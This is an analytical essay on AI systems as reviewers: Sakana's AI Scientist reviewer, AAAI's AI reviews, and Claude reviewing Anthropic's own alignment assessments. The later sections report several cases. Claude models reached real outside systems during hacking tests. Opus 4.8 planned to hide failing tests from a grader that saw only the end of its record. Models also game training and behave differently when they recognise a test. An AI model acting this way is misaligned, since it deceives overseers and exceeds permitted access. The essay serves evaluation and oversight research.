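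The organisers relied on a separate program, rather than either kind of reviewer, to catch invented references. It searched the web for every reference and flagged at least one in 142 of the 253 papers. A failed search doesn't prove that a reference is invented, but a person can quickly check the flagged ones. Complaints about overclaiming came mainly from the papers' human co-authors, who said the models exaggerated weak results. These are all examples rather than counts, so they don't show how often either kind of reviewer missed a fault.

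The models on the panel could also have favoured papers written with help from models made by the same company. OpenAI's models helped write 62.5% of the accepted papers, and Google's and Anthropic's helped write a third each. Bianchi and colleagues don't compare the scores that each model gave to papers from its own family. They suggest that human involvement improved the papers, since AI had done nearly all the work at every stage for 23.3% of submissions but only 14.9% of accepted papers. That is about seven accepted papers, compared with the 11 expected from the share of submissions, and the difference could be due to chance.

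### The reviewer inside the AI Scientist

The AI Scientist, a system built by the Tokyo company Sakana AI and university researchers, chooses a research idea, runs experiments, writes a paper and reviews it. The latest published account of the system, *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), appeared in Nature. The system's Automated Reviewer is a panel made of one model, OpenAI's o4-mini, which reviews a paper five times and then, as chair, combines the reviews into a decision.

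Lu and colleagues tested the reviewer on ICLR papers, whose acceptance decisions are public. For comparison, they used the NeurIPS experiment, treating one committee's decisions as correct and scoring the other committee against them. Balanced accuracy in the table is the average of the share of accepted papers that the reviewer accepts and the share of rejected papers that it rejects.

| | Human committee | Automated Reviewer, 2017–2024 papers | Automated Reviewer, 2025 papers |
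|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 73% | 65% | 63% |
| Balanced accuracy | 66% | 69% | 66% |
| Rejected papers it accepts | 17% | 45% | 52% |
| Accepted papers it rejects | 52% | 17% | 17% |

The 2025 column is the fairer test because o4-mini can't have seen those decisions in training. Lu and colleagues conclude that the Automated Reviewer performs about as well as people, and by balanced accuracy it does. But it makes the opposite kind of mistake, accepting half of the papers that ICLR rejected, whereas the human committee rejected half of the papers that the other committee accepted.

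The Automated Reviewer's error rates matter when someone treats its approval as proof that a paper meets a conference's standard. Suppose a conference would accept 25 of 100 papers. At the 2025 rates, the Automated Reviewer passes about 21 of those 25 and 39 of the other 75, so the conference would accept 35% of the papers it passes, compared with about 48% of those passed by a second human committee. The model's rejections are more reliable than the committee's, since the conference would have accepted only 11% of the papers the model rejects and 17% of those the committee rejects.

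Lu and colleagues also report that the AI reviewer has a higher F1 score than people, 0.67 to 0.49 on the 2025 papers. F1 combines the share of accepted papers that a reviewer also accepts with the share of the reviewer's acceptances that are correct, and it favors lenient reviewers. ICLR accepted about 44% of the papers in the 2025 sample, so a reviewer that accepted everything would score 0.61.

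The comparison isn't exact, because the two conferences received different papers. The ICLR test may also have been easier, because it used original submissions for the rejected papers but final versions for the accepted ones, which their authors could improve after review.

The reviewer's strictness depends heavily on its instructions. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, a longer version of the same paper, tried several variants on a smaller sample. When they told the model to reject papers if it was unsure, it wrongly accepted 18% of rejected papers instead of 45%, but wrongly rejected 41% of accepted papers instead of 15%. When they told it to accept papers if it was unsure, it wrongly accepted 88% of rejected papers. A developer could get a very different verdict on a paper by changing one instruction, much as visitors to the AI Roundtable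 did by rewording their question.

### A paper that people accepted

The team also submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025 that accepted 70% of submissions. They chose the three by hand from 37 drafts and didn't edit them. The workshop's reviewers knew that AI had written some of the submissions, but not which ones. One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, which were high enough for acceptance, and the team withdrew it as planned. The other two didn't qualify for acceptance.

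The Automated Reviewer rejected all three papers when given its usual instructions, which describe a top conference. After the team adjusted the instructions for a workshop, it accepted only the paper that people had accepted. This is encouraging, but a reviewer that accepted one of the three at random would have picked the same paper a third of the time.

The team then examined the accepted paper and its code more closely. About 57% of the test examples also appeared in the training data, which makes the results less reliable. The paper also credited a well-known type of neural network to the wrong people and didn't make clear which part of the network its method acted on. One workshop reviewer, who gave the paper a 7, seems to have misunderstood that last point.

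Neither of the two workshop reviews that Yamada and colleagues reproduce mentions the overlap, and the Automated Reviewer couldn't have found it in the code because it receives only the paper's text. The human reviewers and the model agreed that the paper was good enough for a workshop, but their agreement didn't rule out a fault that neither had checked for.

Lu and colleagues also use the Automated Reviewer as evidence that the system's papers improve as the underlying models get better. This may well be true, but the evidence is weak because the reviewer accepts half of the papers that people reject, and the workshop tested only three papers.

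*AppliedScientist* (2026) gives an AI reviewer even more influence, because its comments guide each revision of a paper and its scores measure the improvement. The researchers first tested the reviewer against conference decisions, which it matched 76.2% of the time. They also scored some revisions with a second AI reviewer whose comments the writing system never saw, a sensible precaution because circular judging had inflated scores in the search tests.

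### An independent evaluation

In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) tested the first (2024) version of the system, using GPT-4o. They gave it two ideas about energy-efficient recommendation software, and it generated ten more. It judged all 12 to be novel, although several were established techniques. Five of the 12 experiments failed because of coding errors, and the other seven produced papers. Four of those papers contained wrong or invented numbers, and one still had the placeholder "Conclusions Here".

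The built-in reviewer correctly rejected all seven papers. It reasonably criticised them for relying on one small dataset, but it didn't mention the missing sections or the flawed results. Anyone who saw only its verdicts would have thought it had detected the papers' worst faults.

Beel and colleagues then gave the reviewer ten papers by people, five of which a conference had accepted. It rejected nine and passed one that people had rejected, so it must have rejected all five accepted papers, though the evaluation gives the number as four. The sample is small, but the result fits a later test by Yamada and colleagues, in which GPT-4o rejected 88% of accepted papers. A reviewer that rejects nearly everything will reject most bad papers whether or not it can identify their flaws.

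Sakana's own validation had looked much better. *The AI Scientist* (2024) reports that the GPT-4o reviewer rejected only 39% of accepted papers in a sample of 500. It also reports a correlation of 0.18 between the reviewer's scores and the average human score, compared with 0.14 between two human reviewers' scores. Both correlations are very low, and the comparison favours the model because an average of several people's scores is less noisy than one person's score.

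### Reviews at a large conference

The AI conference AAAI tested AI reviews on a far larger scale for its 2026 meeting. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that each of 22,977 papers received one AI review, labelled as such, alongside at least two human reviews. The AI reviews cost less than a dollar each and gave no score or recommendation.

The organisers received 5,834 survey responses from authors and committee members. On a scale from −2 to 2, respondents rated the AI reviews higher than the human ones on six of nine qualities. The largest gap was 0.67 points, for identifying technical errors. Respondents also thought the AI reviews made more technical errors and overemphasised minor issues. Among committee members, 46.6% agreed that the AI review had found problems that a person would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it had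 overlooked points that a person would probably have caught.

These opinions come from people who chose to respond and knew which review came from AI. Authors favoured the AI reviews more strongly than committee members did, perhaps partly because a review without a score seems less threatening to a paper. Biswas and colleagues also planted errors in published papers. Their system found more of these errors than a simple prompt did, but this test compared two ways of using AI rather than AI with people.

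### Criticisms judged one at a time

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, come closer to measuring whether reviewers are right. They took the journals' own reviews of 82 papers from Nature and its sister journals, and had GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro review the same manuscripts. They split all the reviews into 2,960 criticisms. Scientists from each paper's field judged whether each criticism was correct, significant and well supported. The scientists also picked the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

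| Reviewer | Correct | Good on all three counts | Number good on all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best human | 92.3% | 48.2% | 544 |
| Worst human | 79.1% | 36.2% | 244 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% | 259 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% | 260 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% | 236 |

By percentage, GPT-5.2 beats even the best human reviewer. But the models could make at most five criticisms per paper, while people could make as many as they liked. Kim and colleagues regard this limit as a handicap for the models. It seems more likely to have raised their percentages, because a reviewer with only five places can leave out its weaker points. In total, the best human reviewers made about twice as many good criticisms as GPT-5.2. (The totals count some criticisms twice, because two scientists judged 27 of the papers.)

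The scientists' judgements aren't perfect ground truth either. Two scientists agreed on whether a criticism was correct 85.8% of the time, but much of that agreement could be chance, since they judged most criticisms correct. Their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.28.

The models often lacked knowledge of a field's customs. GPT-5.2 criticised a particle-physics paper for not publishing details that researchers at CERN normally keep internal. The models also overlooked parts of the papers. Claude Opus 4.5 criticised an air-quality study for not correcting a known bias, although the study included an equation for doing so.

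The AI reviewers' most distinctive strength was reading the code that came with a paper. One scientist was impressed by this and admitted to not doing it regularly because it takes too long. A reviewer that read the code could have found the overlapping data in Sakana's workshop paper.

The models' criticisms overlapped much more than people's did. Kim and colleagues paired every criticism in one review with every criticism in another review of the same paper. The two criticisms made the same point in 3.4% of pairs from two human reviewers and 20.9% of pairs from two models. Part of the gap exists because the human reviews were about twice as long, and longer lists contain more pairs that don't match. Even so, 20.9% is a very large overlap, since two models that made the same four criticisms would match on only 4 of 16 pairs, or 25%.

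One model raised about 27% of a human reviewer's criticisms, about as many as another human reviewer did. Three models together raised 46%, but would have raised about 61% if each had found its 27% independently. People and models complement each other better than models complement one another. About a quarter of the models' criticisms matched nothing in the human reviews, and the scientists judged 82% of those correct. The three models together missed about 41% of the human criticisms that were good on all three counts.

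## Claude's reviews of Anthropic's own safety assessments

Journals and conferences can send a paper to reviewers who had no part in it. According to Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, AI companies do most of the safety testing of their own models and publish the results in system cards, which are technical reports on how a company developed, tested and released a model. Anthropic's cards run to more than 200 pages. One part, the alignment assessment, covers whether a model deceives its users, helps people do harm or pursues aims that nobody gave it.

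In three system cards published between April and June 2026, Anthropic included a review by one of its own models, Claude Mythos Preview, of the card's safety assessment.

### Three reviews by one model

The earliest of these reviews is in the April card for Claude Opus 4.7. Mythos Preview read a near-final draft of the assessment and could look through Anthropic's internal discussions. According to *Mythos Co-evaluated Opus 4.7*, a commentary written on the day of the release, the model called the section "a fair summary" but had some reservations. Some bullet points at the top were milder than the detailed sections below them, or than the wording researchers had used during their work. Staff had written the assessment under time pressure and would have liked longer to explain some results. There was also less evidence from internal use than for some earlier models.

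Readers could have spotted some of the mild wording themselves. The commentary quotes a similar contrast between the card's executive summary and its detailed findings. When researchers suppressed Opus 4.7's internal signs of recognising a test, the model became somewhat more deceptive. Anthropic calls this effect "modest overall" in the executive summary. In the detailed section, it also calls the results "moderately concerning", because some of the model's honesty may depend on treating the situation as a test.

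The time pressure is different because only someone with inside access could have known about it, and mentioning it makes Anthropic look worse. Remarks like this are the best reason to have such a review.

Anthropic printed the prompt for the next review in the May card for Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos Preview had access to many of the company's Slack channels, including most of the discussion about the assessment, and could send other agents to look into particular points. Anthropic asked it whether the draft misrepresented anything important or left out serious concerns, and requested a short opinion that could be published without revealing competitive secrets.

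The model called the draft "a broadly accurate and candid summary". Anthropic had written in the prompt that it would like the section to be "a broadly accurate summary", so the verdict partly repeats the request. But Anthropic also directly asked the model to identify any misrepresentations and omissions, and the model pointed out some weaknesses.

In roughly one training episode in a thousand, Opus 4.8 tried to work out what would please a grader, even where that wasn't the point of the task. Anthropic concluded that this habit had not made the model's behaviour worse. Mythos Preview's most important objection was that no evaluation specifically tested for "training-gaming", in which a model aims at whatever the training rewards instead of what the task is for. Anthropic agreed that it would ideally have better measurements of this. Readers can confirm the objection by looking through the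 tests in the card.

Mythos Preview also recommended that staff confirm that one claim was based on a check of the released model. Anthropic's printed reply doesn't mention this. Readers see only the final text, so they can't tell what staff changed after the review.

In June, Anthropic used nearly the same prompt for the card on Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which are one model with two sets of safeguards. Mythos Preview again judged the assessment fair. It wrote that every substantive concern it had found in the internal record appeared in the section, with figures. It also noted that staff had expected some of the model's regressions as side effects of improvements elsewhere, and that the section didn't explain those decisions.

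In this review the model wrote about "my alignment properties", although the reviewer was Mythos Preview and the subject was Mythos 5. Anthropic pointed out the mistake and also found the review slightly warmer than the model's accompanying list of possible concerns seemed to justify. The confusion may have added a little to the warmth, since judges tend to favour work labelled as their own, or the model may just write warmly. Anthropic printed the review without the list, though the list would probably have been more useful because people could have checked its items one at a time.

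### How much three favourable reviews are worth

For the reviews of Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5, Anthropic told Claude to avoid reading earlier reviews of this kind, because it had found that Claude otherwise came across its review of the Opus 4.7 card and wrote a very similar one. Even if the instruction worked, three favourable reviews by the same model would be weaker evidence than three separate opinions.

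Anthropic could measure how often Mythos Preview notices an omission by taking a finished section, deleting or softening a serious concern that staff had discussed on Slack, and asking the model for a review. This would be easier than testing a panel's review of its own design, because Anthropic would know exactly what it had changed. Anthropic doesn't mention such a test in its accounts of the May and June reviews.

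Comparing a draft with internal discussions can show that Anthropic reported what its staff believed. But even a perfect reviewer couldn't use that comparison to establish that the staff were right, or to find a problem that none of them had noticed.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes such a problem. During tests of hacking skills, Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. One of the four incidents happened in January 2026, before any of the three reviews. Anthropic found it only in August, so a reviewer searching Slack in the spring would presumably have found no discussion of it.

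That incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, so it wasn't an omission from the three cards. But the incidents made Anthropic less certain about the risk from misalignment, so it raised its rating from "very low" in the card for Mythos 5 to "low" in the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. The executive summary of the Mythos 5 card said "low" by mistake for the first 16 days, but Mythos Preview could not have caught this error if it saw only the alignment section.

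The January incident came to light because Anthropic staff had to gather records for METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. While doing so, they came across a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic had earlier used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts, but that search had missed this set.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. It found the same four incidents, and no others were as serious. Human review would have been impractical, since one person spending a minute on each transcript would need about 77 working years.

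Finding the four known incidents again was also a small test of the search. A search that caught only half of such incidents would find all four about 6% of the time (0.5⁴), so this one probably catches more than half. But four cases are too few to show that it catches nearly all of them, especially if staff designed it with those four in mind.

### An audit with two investigators

Much of the evidence in the alignment assessment also comes from Claude models. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic ran an automated audit in which one model, the investigator, tries to draw out bad behaviour from the model under test. The investigator starts from a short description of a scenario. It can write the tested model's instructions, play the user, make up tool results, and rewind the conversation to try something else. A judge model scores the session on several dozen traits, such as deceiving the user or cooperating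 with misuse, on a scale up to 10.

Staff wrote most of the roughly 1,300 scenarios by hand. Mythos Preview and a version of Opus 4.7 without the usual safeguards each ran the scenarios, for about 2,600 sessions per model tested, and scored the results. Anthropic expected the altered Opus 4.7 to be especially good at drawing out misuse.

Opus 4.8 scored better on behaviour than Opus 4.7 and about the same as Mythos Preview. The audit also produced unwelcome findings, such as Opus 4.8 occasionally giving substantial help to simulated users who wanted to develop biological weapons. Simple favouritism doesn't explain the ranking, because Opus 4.7 scored below Opus 4.8 even though a version of Opus 4.7 was one of the investigators.

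Anthropic reports that the two investigators generally agreed, and that switching investigators never turned a significant advantage for one model into a significant disadvantage. This is a weak test of agreement, because one investigator could still find a clear improvement where the other found none.

The two models' agreement shows that the results don't depend heavily on which one did the work. It is weaker evidence that the scores are right, because two models from one company may share the same assumptions. At the correlation Kohli found between judges of the same family, two judges count as about 1.4 independent ones, though the figure for this audit could be quite different.

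For the assessment, Opus 4.7 also summarised several hundred thousand transcripts from the training of Opus 4.8 and rated how surprising or worrying the behaviour was. It scored about 1,000 conversations for how closely Opus 4.8 followed Claude's constitution, which sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave.

Anthropic acknowledges that these constitution scores may reflect Opus 4.7's biases, and that a model may score well just because it reasons like its grader. Anthropic doesn't think this had much effect, citing its test of whether Claude favours work labelled as Claude's, but that test measures only the effect of the label.

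A shared bias does less damage when Anthropic compares one Claude model with another, since it probably affects both scores in a similar way. It matters more for comparisons with other companies' models, or for deciding whether a model is safe enough to release. Human experts also spent more than a hundred hours on the assessment and read hundreds or thousands of transcripts themselves.

A model may also try to influence its judge. During internal use, Opus 4.8 worked in a program where another model, the grader, checked whether it had finished its task. The grader saw only the last 400 kilobytes of the record and kept telling Opus 4.8 to continue because some software tests had failed. Opus 4.8 opened the program, decided the grader was wrong, and planned to avoid the word "failed" and produce enough successful output to push the failures out of the grader's view. Anthropic describes such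 attempts as very rare, and its automated monitoring detected this one.

### Judges and testers from outside

One way to check for a bias towards Claude is to add judges from other companies. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.8 includes a comparison run by the nonprofit Meridian Labs and the UK government's AI Security Institute. They ran 346 scenarios in Petri, a public tool for audits of this kind, with Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as the investigators. Those two models and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored every session, and the published results average their scores. Opus 4.8 was the best of the publicly available models on nearly all of the six measures.

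This is better evidence than agreement between two Claude models, because a bias specific to Claude would affect only one of the three judges. Publishing each judge's scores separately would show whether Opus 4.7 scored Claude higher than the other two did. The average could still be wrong if all three judges make the same mistake, as models from different companies often do.

AISI also ran tests of its own choosing on an early version of Opus 4.8, and Anthropic quotes its conclusions. The model played a research agent inside an AI company, and AISI looked for attempts to undermine safety research. It saw none that the model started by itself. In another test, AISI altered the record to show that the model had already begun such an attempt. Opus 4.8 continued it 1% of the time, compared with 7% for Mythos Preview.

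These tests partly address the concern about shared assumptions, because people outside Anthropic decided what to look for. AISI still advised caution because the scenarios were few and partly artificial, and because Opus 4.8 could often recognise a test. It distinguished real sessions from synthetic copies of the same tasks with 79% accuracy.

A model that behaves better when it recognises a test can mislead any tester, inside or outside the company that made it. The problem may be worse when a model plays the user. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 could easily distinguish the fully simulated sessions in its audit from real ones, probably because text written by models contains subtle clues.

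Later models seem to recognise tests more often. In its November card for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic reported that in 43% of audit sessions the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice. This figure also depends on models, since a judge model assigned the scores after an investigator had examined Mythos 5.2's internal activity. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how, or how much, recognising a test changed the model's behaviour.

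That criticism and Mythos Preview's point about training-gaming each concern a measurement that Anthropic should have made. Mythos Preview had access to the company's internal discussions, while cheema seems to have needed only the published card. A careful outside reader may be as good at finding this kind of gap as a reviewer with inside access.

### What human reviewers could see

Anthropic has also used human reviewers. An internal stress-testing team and METR reviewed its 2025 pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models. More recently, the company has added Claude's opinion to this kind of document. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, has a section of about two pages called "Claude's review of this risk assessment".

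METR also assessed whether Claude Mythos 5.1 could speed up AI research. According to METR (2026), Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with one staff member. METR could use the model for ten business days and see its reasoning. It ran a few tests of its own, including a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible.

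The table compares this review with Claude's and with two other outside reviews.

| Reviewer | Main material | Relationship to Anthropic | Control over the published text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, on Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 | Draft alignment sections and many internal Slack channels | Anthropic's own model | Anthropic wrote the prompt and chose what to print |
| METR, on Mythos 5.1 | Benchmark scores, a questionnaire, an interview and ten business days with the model | Outside organisation with an unpaid agreement | METR wrote the draft, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text |
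| UK AISI, on Opus 4.8 | An early version of the model | Government body | AISI sent its conclusions to Anthropic, which quoted them |
| Simula, on the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Published cards from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google | Outside research centre | Simula published its own analysis |

Claude had the widest view of what staff were saying, while METR depended mostly on what Anthropic chose to supply. Claude can also read far more than a person can in the days before a release. METR's observations on Mythos 5.2, by contrast, date from 23 September, almost seven weeks before the model's release. METR (2026) recommends its later assessment of AI research at Anthropic for a broader picture, because it had much more internal information by then.

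METR is independent of Anthropic, and if Anthropic edited METR's summary in a way that changed its meaning, METR could withhold its approval and publicly explain why. Claude has no comparable power. Anthropic trained Claude, wrote its instructions for the review, and could have run the review any number of times before choosing one to publish. Nothing suggests that Anthropic picked a flattering review, and the published reviews do contain criticism, but readers have to trust that it didn't.

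These differences come more from how Anthropic arranged the reviews than from any difference between people and models. Anthropic could let METR or AISI write the prompt, run Claude on the internal discussions and decide which parts of the answer to publish. That would combine Claude's speed and access with outside control. Confidentiality would be an obstacle, though outside staff could work under the same restrictions on trade secrets and dangerous information that Anthropic gives Claude. The reviewer would still be a Claude model, so it would be sensible to add a second model from another company.

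### How much of the research Claude leads

Anthropic also uses its models' ratings to estimate how much of its AI research and development they lead. In September 2026 it published an estimate that Claude had led 26% of this work in August under human supervision, up from under 1% in February.

This estimate would be too high if the models credited Claude too readily. The low figure for February is somewhat reassuring, because raters that often mistook people's work for Claude's would probably have produced a figure above 1%. But people and models now share more of the work, so it may be harder to tell who led a project. The staff involved could check the estimate by rating a random sample of projects without seeing the models' ratings.

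*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports the nearest outside figure, METR's estimate that AI had made research and development at Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly up to three times. This estimate measures speed rather than the share of work Claude does. If Claude took over 26% of the work completely and instantly, and everything else went on as before, people would finish in 74% of the time, a speed-up of only 1.35 times. To reach 1.9, AI would also have to make the remaining work about 1.4 times as fast. That is quite possible, so the two estimates are compatible, but METR's doesn't confirm Anthropic's.

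In the September card for Opus 5.5, Anthropic wrote that its internal measures showed no sustained AI-driven doubling of the pace of development. METR's main estimate is just below a doubling, and its upper figure is well above it. Mowshowitz disagrees with Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 doesn't reach its threshold for the risks of automated research. Estimates this uncertain make it hard to show whether the pace has doubled, and a rating of who led each project can't determine that either.
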